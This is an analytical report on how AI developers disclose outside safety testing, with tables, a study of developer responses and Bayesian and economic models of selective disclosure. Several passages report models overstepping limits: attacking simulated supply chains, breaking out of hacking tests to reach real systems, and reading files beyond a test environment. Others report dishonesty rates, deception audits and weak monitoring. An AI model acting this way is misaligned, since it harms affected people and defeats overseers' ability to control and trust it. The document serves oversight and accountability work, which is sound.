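In 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that at least one tester of Grok 4 had received a helpful-only or base model with no filters, and that the longest testing period was more than five weeks. OpenAI, which named nine testers for GPT-5, offered the same top level of access, but its longest testing period was two to three weeks. Of the three companies that stated a maximum period, OpenAI was the only one that named its testers, and it reported the shortest period.

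xAI said that the outside testers finished before it began using the model widely in-house, and that it did not log or keep their prompts or the model's answers. It also said that testers could publish their work after a company review and possible redactions. Under those terms, a tester could in principle have identified themselves publicly with xAI's agreement. The institute's entry does not record which risks the testers examined.

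xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) fills in part of that gap. xAI reported there that third-party testing had placed the model's hacking ability below that of a human professional. So its claim of outside testing did not rest on the questionnaire alone, as the institute's entry suggests. Excluding questionnaire answers, four developers had claimed outside testing by late 2025, one more than the institute's sources indicate.

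For a later model, xAI disclosed almost the reverse. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, it described what outside testers did but not the access they had. They tried to get past the model's refusals in a range of areas, mainly those with catastrophic risks, and audited it for deception and scheming. xAI called them "third-party evaluators" and did not give their names, their number or the dates of the testing. It also did not say whether its filter for dangerous chemical and biological requests was on during the tests.

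xAI did not report what they found either. It published its own results on both subjects. On a test of whether the model lies under pressure, it recorded a dishonesty rate of 27%, down from 43% for Grok 4. On a test that asks an AI agent to carry out plainly malicious tasks, such as fraud, the violation rate was 30%. A reader can't tell whether the outside evaluators reached similar conclusions, or whether xAI changed anything because of their work.

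The outside testers had only an "early snapshot" of Grok 4.20, while xAI's own figures come from the final version unless it states otherwise. Unlike Google, xAI does not discuss how similar the two versions were. The difference could be large, because the outside testers examined behaviour that xAI shapes in training, such as refusing illegal requests and avoiding deception and other harmful tendencies. The early snapshot may have had less of this training, so the released model could be safer than the one they tested.

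The Grok 4.20 card may also explain the ambiguous entry for xAI in the institute's 2026 index. If the institute meant this card, xAI had made a testing claim without naming the tester, and the 2026 rate is one in five rather than zero.

### Developers that do not mention outside testing

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, unlike Google and xAI, had made no claims about outside testing, according to the institute's 2026 index. Outsiders may still have tested their models. Anyone with the right equipment can download DeepSeek's R1, for example, and test it without the company's involvement. But these three companies give buyers no evidence that outsiders tested a model before release, while Google gives them at least a summary.

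The table lists what each developer disclosed. Access and testing periods are the most that any one tester received.

| Developer | Document | Who tested | What they tested | Access | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: technical report and questionnaire, 2025 | Not named | Autonomous systems, hacking, weapons, risks to society | Black-box, filters off; three to five weeks | Preview 05-06 |
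| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro safety report, November 2025 | Not named, except Panoplia Laboratories for one trial | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Not stated | "Similar earlier version"; the Panoplia trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro card, February 2026 | No outside testing mentioned | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon safety report, October 2026 (table of contents) | Not shown in headings | Weapons, hacking, manipulation | Not shown in headings | Not shown in headings |
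| xAI | Grok 4: questionnaire, 2025 | Not named | Not stated; the model card mentions hacking | Helpful-only or base model; more than five weeks | Final round of safety tests used the released version |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | Not named | Refusals, deception and scheming | Not stated | "Early snapshot" |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | Public documents up to 3 June 2026, as the Future of Life Institute reviewed them | No outside testing mentioned | – | – | – |

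## When testers are named, what is still missing?

Naming a tester lets readers question it and check its record, but they may still not know what the tester was free to publish or whether the developer fixed the problems. OpenAI and Anthropic now name several outside testers, some of whom publish their own reports. These reports contain far more detail than Google's and xAI's summaries of tests by unnamed testers. The largest gap is in the public record of how developers respond to findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations and found no specific, publicly documented response from the developer for 154 of them.

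### GPT-5's nine testers

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the best-documented earlier case. The Future of Life Institute recorded nine testers and what each examined. SecureBio tested biological risks and Pattern Labs tested hacking. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, sabotage work or copy itself beyond its developer's control, and Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive actions. FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards, as did Gray Swan through its Arena platform. The US and UK government institutes covered hacking, biology and chemistry, while Microsoft's AI Red Team covered a range of harms, including psychological and social ones.

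Naming testers can help readers identify their connections to the developer. For example, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and a reader could not learn this from a phrase such as "external experts".

OpenAI disclosed the highest level of access that any tester had and said that testers received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. It did not say which testers had which level of access. OpenAI later explained that the biology and hacking testers had worked with safeguards both on and off. It also said that "several other organizations" could read the model's reasoning, but did not name them. This omission matters for tests of deception, because the only evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming may be in its reasoning.

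OpenAI also controlled what its system card said about the tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI summarized each tester's main findings and showed the tester the summary before release to check the facts. It also published excerpts that the testers had written or agreed to, but it had the final say over the card's contents. Testers could therefore correct mistakes but couldn't require OpenAI to include an unwelcome result.

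METR published its own full report, with a warning at the top that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. No other METR report on its website had needed that approval. The warning gives readers reason to be careful, but they can't tell from it whether OpenAI changed anything.

Testers could publish without approval if they tested the released model independently, but they needed OpenAI's permission to publish results from before the release. The contract excerpts OpenAI published suggest this restriction can continue after launch, because they define "Non-Public Models" to include unreleased "versions and snapshots". A tester who found a problem in an early checkpoint could still need permission to publish it after the finished model was released. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality after two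 years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in about 15 months, so after two years the findings might concern a model few people still used.

OpenAI's account also doesn't show which of the nine testers the company paid. OpenAI pays assessors in money, in credits for using its models, or both, but it did not say which of them turned the payment down.

The testing also finished after OpenAI had begun using GPT-5 widely inside the company, so METR's final conclusions came too late to inform that decision, although earlier results may have reached OpenAI in time. The timing matters for sabotage and self-copying, two of the risks METR examined, because they could arise as soon as staff give a model real work and access to internal systems. It may be acceptable for risks that arise mainly on release, such as helping a member of the public make a weapon.

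### Z.ai and Meta

Z.ai's terms for outside testers look more generous than OpenAI's. Its named tester for GLM-4.6 was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could publish without its approval once the model was released. It also said it set no limit on the number of queries, kept no record of them, and gave at least one tester a helpful-only or base model.

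However, Z.ai's answers contain little about the academy's tests beyond the phrase "general safety issues", and the institute's entry records no dates, methods or results. The entry also mentions outside evaluations of hacking, scheming and situational awareness, which finished before broad internal use of the model, but doesn't make clear whether the academy carried them out. Someone could ask the academy to confirm the claim, but it is so vague that almost any safety test would make it true.

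The academy's independence is also hard to judge. Z.ai does not own it, but it is under an industry ministry and may have its own reasons to want a Chinese model to look safe. The UK and US institutes belong to governments with similar interests in their countries' AI companies, but UK AISI publishes detailed findings, including unfavorable ones, that readers can examine for signs of bias.

Meta named eight testers in the 2026 safety index but did not say how long the testing lasted, so readers can't tell how thorough it was.

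### The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Sequitur Research, one of the testers the card names, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. According to the card, as quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and plan how to check the results. The card also has a section on UK AISI's alignment tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* under the heading "Misaligned!", so OpenAI does not seem to have limited the card to flattering results.

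The testers' own reports give much more detail. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It tested the same underlying model with full safeguards, with the biological filters off, and with neither filters nor refusal training. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

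SecureBio's main finding concerned the DNA-screening task it had also used on GPT-5.6 Sol. With the filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with ways to evade the screening, and SecureBio warned that this help could also apply to a dangerous sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the filters off.

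Ordinary users would not have seen the difference, because every version with full safeguards always refused the task. The difference mattered for anyone who got past the filters or had permission to work without them. SecureBio reported what was wrong, which version had the problem and when OpenAI fixed it. A perfect score on the same task does not by itself show that the model now refuses other dangerous requests as reliably.

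UK AISI also published its results separately. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in, and both models broke into it. The institute tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled and warned that the results do not describe the public product. It had already published an unfavourable result on the earlier model in September, when *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two previous OpenAI models did. A language model simulated the whole environment for that test, so no real system was at risk.

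These publications came after the models' release. UK AISI's hacking results on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two weeks after launch and SecureBio's report a day later, so a buyer deciding on launch day had to rely on OpenAI's card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on UK AISI's and Apollo Research's alignment tests and is dated 3 September, 25 days before UK AISI published its own account of the unauthorised attacks.

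Anthropic spreads its information about outside testing through very long documents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but the general section on external testing is less than a page long and names nobody. In that section, Anthropic says that it ran most of the evaluations itself, and that outsiders tested versions of the model with training against harmful answers, versions without it, or both. The section refers readers to later sections for each tester's contribution, so a reader who wants a complete list of testers has to search the whole card.

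In the summary at the front of the card, Anthropic wrote that METR's findings were "consistent with" its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. The summary also disclosed that a "partner" had seen Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. A later section of the card covers the incident, but someone who reads only the summary learns which tester supported Anthropic's assessment and not which one reported the incident.

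The card for the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also covers testing by METR and UK AISI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's report on the model's capabilities and UK AISI's alignment testing under separate headings.

The table uses the same columns as the one for developers that did not name their testers, with one added for publication.

| Developer | Document | Who tested | What they tested | Access | Version tested | Publication by the tester |
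|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: public documents and questionnaire, 2025 | Nine named organisations | Biology, chemistry, hacking, AI research, deception, safeguards, social harms | Up to helpful-only or base model, filters off; two to three weeks | Early checkpoints and launch candidates | Needs approval for pre-release results |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: SecureBio's report, December 2026 | SecureBio | Biological knowledge, multi-step tasks, refusals | Safeguards on, filters off, and no safeguards; about two and a half weeks | One checkpoint with several sets of safeguards, later updated | Own report, after release |
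| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: UK AISI's report, December 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | Hacking safeguards off | GPT-6.2 Astra, alongside two earlier models | Own report, after release |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: public documents, 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Misalignment | Remote connection, no data kept; less than a week | Early snapshot (UK AISI); pre-release snapshot (Apollo) | After company review and possible redaction |
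| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 | METR; an unnamed "partner" in the summary | AI research (METR) | With refusal training, without it, or both | "Different iterations" | Not stated in the general section |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 card, November 2026 (headings) | METR, UK AISI | Capabilities (METR), alignment (UK AISI) | Not shown in headings | Not shown in headings | Not shown in headings |
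| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: questionnaire, 2025 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | "General safety issues" | Up to helpful-only or base model; no query limits | Not stated | Free after release |

A named tester can also come under scrutiny. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so. Anthropic published its analysis alongside an independent report from UK AISI, so readers can compare the two accounts and see that the test's design contributed to the incident.

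### What reviewers saw and could not show

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had the internal version of the report, while the public had a redacted one. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

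The internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version includes an appendix of about eight pages on monitoring, but readers could still come away with too favourable an impression. This could have happened without any intent to mislead, because a company that removes details for security reasons may also remove its clearest examples of failure.

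METR's review alerted the public to the problem without revealing the examples. Readers have reason to trust Anthropic's monitoring less, but they can't judge how weak the monitoring was or whether they would have agreed with the review. They have to rely on METR's judgement, which they can do only because they know who METR is.

The reviewers had limited access, however. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked from the internal report alone, so they depended on what Anthropic chose to write down. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept its conclusions.

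METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz gives METR's estimate as a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

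The terms gave readers some protection. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and state whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is considerably better than a report with undisclosed redactions, because readers know where evidence is missing.

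Even so, the redactions limit how well anyone else can evaluate the assessment. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to put it together. Outside experts might interpret that evidence differently if they could see it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, shows what deeper access can add. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two months earlier, the Mythos 5.1 card had described METR's test results as consistent with Anthropic's view of the risk. That was a different exercise on a newer model, and the description may have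 been accurate. But readers cannot tell from a phrase like "consistent with" whether a tester who agrees that the overall risk is low also agrees with the company about whether a warning threshold has been crossed.

In these two cases, the reviewers with less access published without redactions, while those with more access had to leave out most of their best evidence. Two cases don't establish a rule, but it makes sense to expect one because a company that shows reviewers more confidential material has more to protect when they publish.

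### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment is meant to avoid the limits of a review based on selected documents. Evaluators work inside the company for a time, with access closer to an employee's. They can look for records nobody thought to send them and question the staff who run a system, as METR's employee did when attacking Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026.

Anthropic expanded the arrangement that autumn, announcing on 15 October that it had begun giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment staff. It also supplied company hardware and workspace, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. But the November redactions show that a company without a veto over the conclusions can still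 remove much of the evidence for them.

Preparing for outside review can reveal what a company's own checks missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while collecting material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

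Without METR's involvement, Anthropic might have gone on believing there were three incidents. An outside tester that only sent questions to the finished model could not have found the fourth, because it was in the company's old records.

Embedded evaluators are also more at risk of losing their independence than other testers, because they work beside the people they are assessing and depend on the company for access, equipment and desks. Over time they may become reluctant to embarrass their hosts, or start to share the company's assumptions. Readers can't measure this from outside, but it helps to know how long the evaluators stayed, who paid them and whether the company could end the arrangement early, which their names alone don't reveal.

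### Whether developers act on the findings

A report from a named tester can describe a serious problem in detail and still leave readers unsure whether the developer fixed it. In the Belfer Center study, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to find out how often developers respond. They collected 449 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

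Most of these findings did not call for a response. The researchers classified 211, about 19%, as adverse findings from actual tests that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own public safety frameworks. They then looked at 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk.

For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no "specific and proportionate" response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, rather than a general promise to study the problem. The company itself also had to document it publicly "with explicit attribution", which presumably means crediting the evaluation that prompted it.

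The researchers also found little public evidence that governments acted on the findings. They documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings without a documented response, so it doesn't show that developers ignored all 154. A company may have fixed a problem without announcing the fix, or announced it without crediting the outsiders. It may have said little because a detailed description of a repaired weakness can help people attack similar systems. General improvements in training may also have removed the fault from a later model without anyone linking them to the finding.

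SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how the study could fail to count a real fix. OpenAI supplied a safer version after SecureBio reported the refusal problem, and SecureBio publicly described what happened. The case is not in the study, which had a cut-off of August 2026. Under the study's definition, SecureBio's account would not be enough by itself, because OpenAI would also have to document the change and attribute it.

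The true rate of response could therefore be much higher than the documented one. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%. There is no evidence for that figure, and nobody outside the companies has the information to give a better one. Even when a response is documented, the fix may not have worked. Someone has to repeat the test to find out, as SecureBio did.

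The 86% also doesn't apply directly to the tests that developers describe in their system cards. The study includes academic work, and academics can test a public model without the developer's cooperation. A company may respond more often to testers it invited, because it hears from them before release and can still change the model. But the study could count only published findings, so if a developer did not let a tester publish an unfavourable result, that result would be missing from the 1,120 findings, whether or not the developer had acted on it.

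## How much should a reader believe a claim that omits the tester and the method?

A reader should believe such a claim a little. When a developer says that outsiders tested its model and found nothing serious, that is some evidence against a serious problem, but much weaker evidence than a clean result from a test known to be good. How much weight the statement deserves depends on how likely the test was to find a problem and whether the developer would have reported a bad result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can combine rough estimates of both.

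### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 new models, 200 (20%) have a serious problem and 800 do not. Outsiders test every model. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means it flags a problem in 5% of the models that have none.

Suppose the test has a detection power of 80%. It finds the problem in 160 of the 200 bad models and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 40 of the 800 sound models and passes the other 760. That leaves 800 models with a clean result, of which 40 have a serious problem:

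40 / (40 + 760) = 5%

A clean result from this test cuts the chance of a serious problem from 20% to 5%. If the test detected only 10% of the bad models, it would miss 180 of the 200, and a clean result would cut the chance only to about 19% (180 / (180 + 760)), so the reader would learn almost nothing from it.

If the developer doesn't describe the test, the reader can't tell which of these results applies. A reader who thinks the two tests are equally likely should expect 110 missed problems, the average of 40 and 180. The chance is then 110 / (110 + 760), or about 13%.

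Now suppose that the developer also leaves adverse findings unreported half the time and publishes the same reassuring sentence instead. It can do this without lying, because it may read a worrying result as "no serious concerns". On average the tests flag 90 bad models and 40 sound ones. Half of each group, 45 and 20, now also get a clean claim, so the chance of a serious problem behind such a claim rises to 155 / (155 + 780), or about 17%.

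| What the reader assumes | Bad models with a clean claim (of 200) | Sound models with a clean claim (of 800) | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, all findings reported | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| 10% power, all findings reported | 180 | 760 | 19% |
| Either test equally likely, all findings reported | 110 | 760 | 13% |
| Either test equally likely, half of adverse findings unreported | 155 | 780 | 17% |
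| 80% power, half of adverse findings unreported | 120 | 780 | 13% |

The same calculation works for any starting point if the reader uses odds, the number of bad models for each sound one:

odds after the claim = odds before × (1 − *rd*) / (1 − *rf*)

Here *d* is the detection power, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *r* is the chance that the developer reports an adverse finding. The strong, fully reported test multiplies the odds by about 0.2, and the vague claim in the fourth row multiplies them by about 0.8. A reader who starts at 50% would end at 17% after the strong test and 44% after the vague claim. One who starts at 5% would end at about 1% or 4%, respectively.

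Because *r* and *d* are multiplied, a good test can't make up for bad reporting. The last row of the table shows an excellent test whose adverse findings are reported only half the time. It leaves the reader at 13%, about the same as a test of unknown quality whose result is certain to be reported.

### Access, method and detection power

When a developer omits the access or the method, the reader cannot estimate *d*. A limit on queries, for example, can greatly reduce *d*. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000 and the tester would recognise it. A tester who sends 100 independent prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one such answer. With 1,600 prompts, the chance is about 80%. The weak and strong tests in the example could therefore be the same test run with different numbers of prompts.

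Testers with deeper access don't have to rely on chance in this way. In their January paper on access, Charnock and colleagues explain that prompting cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's abilities. Citing Casper and colleagues, they report that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). Attacks that use the model's internals have uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting missed. Deeper access can also reduce false alarms, because it gives testers more context for an odd result.

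Short testing periods have a similar effect. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and they usually can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed. Many of the testing periods developers have disclosed were that short.

Black-box tests are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. The same test can therefore have high detection power for problems in ordinary use but low power for misuse by someone who steals the weights. Testing an early version, as xAI's testers did with Grok 4.20, can also lower *d*, because later training may introduce new problems.

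### Identity, independence and bad news

The tester's name and independence mainly affect *r*, the chance that readers hear about an adverse finding. A developer has a reason to describe the results fairly if it knows the tester can contradict it in public. Public contradiction is less likely when the tester is unnamed.

Some named evaluators have told readers how complete the published record is. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and committed to publishing an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that none of the companies' redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers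 can use such statements to raise their estimate of *r*, but only because they know who made them.

Naming the tester has less effect if the tester's contract gives the developer control over publication, as OpenAI's does for pre-release results. Payment can also lower *r* before any contract applies, because a tester who hopes for more work may soften a finding in the first draft.

Readers can also use the developer's own record. Google disclosed the deception finding on Gemini 3 Pro, which is a reason to raise *r*. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 gives no such reason because it reports no outside findings.

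### Hiring several testers and reporting one

A developer can mislead readers without misdescribing any test. Suppose it hires three testers, each with an 80% chance of detecting a serious problem, and mentions only one that found nothing. If the problem exists and the testers' errors are independent, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that at least one tester misses it and the developer has a clean result to publish.

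Of the 200 bad models in the example, about 98 would get a clean report this way, along with nearly all 800 sound ones. The chance that a model with a clean report has a serious problem is therefore 98 / (98 + 800), or about 11%. A reader who believed there had been only one test would put it at 5%. With ten testers, the chance would be 18%, close to the 20% it was before any testing, even though the published test was good and the developer described it accurately. If the developer had hired three testers and published clean results from all three, the chance would have fallen to about 0.2%.

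Real testers' errors are unlikely to be independent. If all three receive the same restricted version for the same few days, they will tend to miss the same things. The developer then gains less by choosing among them, but three clean results are also weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

Economists have studied the same problem in credit ratings. In their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) cite work by Skreta and Veldkamp showing that when sellers shop for ratings and disclose them selectively, the published ratings are biased even if every agency's estimate is unbiased.

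Omitting a finding can also be harmless. A developer may learn of a problem, fix it, have the model retested and publish only the second result. The first result doesn't count against the released model if the fix worked. But readers can't distinguish this from shopping for a favourable tester unless the developer says how many tests it commissioned and what happened after each.

### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

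The developer chose to leave the method out, and that choice is evidence the reader has so far ignored by giving the strong and weak tests equal weight. In 1981 two economists argued that buyers who draw conclusions from what sellers leave out can force them to disclose everything.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples and know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or make a vague statement, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers will pay only for the worst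 box consistent with the statement, the seller does best by giving the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a "persuasion game". A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but can't falsify any. If the buyer can tell when something is missing and assumes the worst about it, the salesman's best strategy is full disclosure. With many sellers, the best one discloses to stand out, then the next best does, until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process "unravelling".

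On this argument, an AI developer whose testers had five weeks with a helpful-only model would say so, and one whose testers had three weeks would then do the same. Readers would assume that a developer giving no details had used the weakest test possible. In the example, that assumption raises the reader's estimate from 13% to 19%. A reader who also assumed that the developer would never report an adverse finding would ignore the claim and stay at 20%.

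In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, five of the nine developers had no named tester, whereas the unravelling argument predicts that at most the worst would not disclose. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling, several of them strong, and found that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets.

### How the assumptions fit AI safety reports

In Grossman's model, sellers make statements that anyone can check afterwards at no cost. He recognised that many statements aren't like this. For example, nobody can verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" is too vague. "Independent experts found no serious concerns" is also too vague to verify. A stated number of testing days is easier to check, but a reader still needs a tester to ask or a record to consult.

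The seller must also know the product's quality, and buyers must know that the seller knows. Developers don't fully understand the risks of their own models, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so silence about a danger may reflect ignorance. But they know whom they hired to test a model, for how long and with what access. The assumption therefore holds much better for details of the test than for the safety of the model, and readers have more reason to be suspicious when a developer mentions a test but omits those details than when it doesn't mention a danger.

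If the developer doesn't mention outside testing, readers may not know whether there was any. Safety frameworks don't settle the question, because the largest developers promise outside tests only where "appropriate" or feasible, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. Milgrom's result doesn't settle it either, because his buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He left aside the case where nobody can verify how much data the salesman holds, which is usually the situation for readers of a system card.

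In Milgrom's analysis of a buyer who can take in only some of the data, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A reader can reasonably make the same assumption about a card that mentions one tester of several, but only if they know that there were several.

Another assumption is that tests can be ranked on a single scale of quality. Tests of AI models differ in access, duration, subject and the tester's skill, so it isn't obvious whether one week with access to the model's weights is better than three weeks of black-box testing. Readers also have different priorities. A hospital may care most about false answers, and a government about weapons. Without an agreed ranking, "the worst test consistent with the claim" has no single meaning.

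Silence is also weaker evidence of poor quality when disclosure is costly. Dranove and Jin explain that only sellers above some level of quality then disclose, so the silent sellers include mediocre ones as well as the worst. Publishing a biological test in full could reveal hazardous information, so a developer with an excellent test might leave out part of the method. This possibility weakens a missing protocol as evidence of a poor test more than it weakens a missing name.

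Sellers disclose the quality of their products because buyers will pay more for better ones and know roughly how good or bad they can be. Most customers probably don't choose an AI model by how well outsiders tested it, and few could say what a good test looks like, so a developer may gain little by describing one.

Sellers may also all keep quiet if disclosure would lower demand for the whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, which were reluctant to disclose long-term harm even if some brands were less harmful than others. An AI company might similarly hesitate to publish detailed accounts of its model deceiving people, even if competitors' models deceive more.

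If readers mark down a developer that reports a test without details, but not one that reports no test, developers' easiest response is to stop mentioning tests or stop commissioning them. Dranove and Jin review theoretical work that found a similar danger in mandatory disclosure, which can lead sellers to gather less information about their own products. To avoid rewarding silence about testing, readers have to judge it at least as harshly as a vague claim.

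### Are people sceptical enough?

Unravelling would fail if readers interpreted silence too generously, even if every other assumption held. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

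By Grossman's reasoning, a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1. A receiver who draws no conclusion from the silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Jin and colleagues found that senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and that many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed numbers. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected to benefit from withholding tended to withhold more.

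The receivers lacked scepticism when they got no repeated feedback. Readers of system cards are in a similar or worse position, because they rarely find out what an undisclosed test contained, and a model's first year without visible harm is little evidence that the test was good. The players also knew that the sender had a number and could not lie about it, while most readers can't be as sure about a developer. But regulators and professional buyers may be warier than people playing a laboratory game, so we can't infer from the experiment how far the readers who matter most are misled.

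If enough readers are too trusting, a vague claim is an easy way to look safe. Critics call this "safetywashing", and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* treats it as a risk of disclosure rules that reward the appearance of safety.

### How little a certifier may reveal

Testers could in principle solve the problem by publishing everything themselves, but a profit-seeking tester may have reason not to. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under a range of conditions, a certifier with no competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can capture a large share of the gains from trade even though buyers learn very little.

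Ordinary product certification often leaves out details too. Certifiers that award a pass or fail, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how much detail certifiers give the public.

Lizzeri's model fits AI testing imperfectly, because the certifier in the model decides what to disclose, whereas an AI developer often controls what readers see. A vague claim may also contain less information than a pass mark. A pass on a published electrical safety standard has a definite meaning, but a reader of "no serious concerns" doesn't know what the standard was or who set it.

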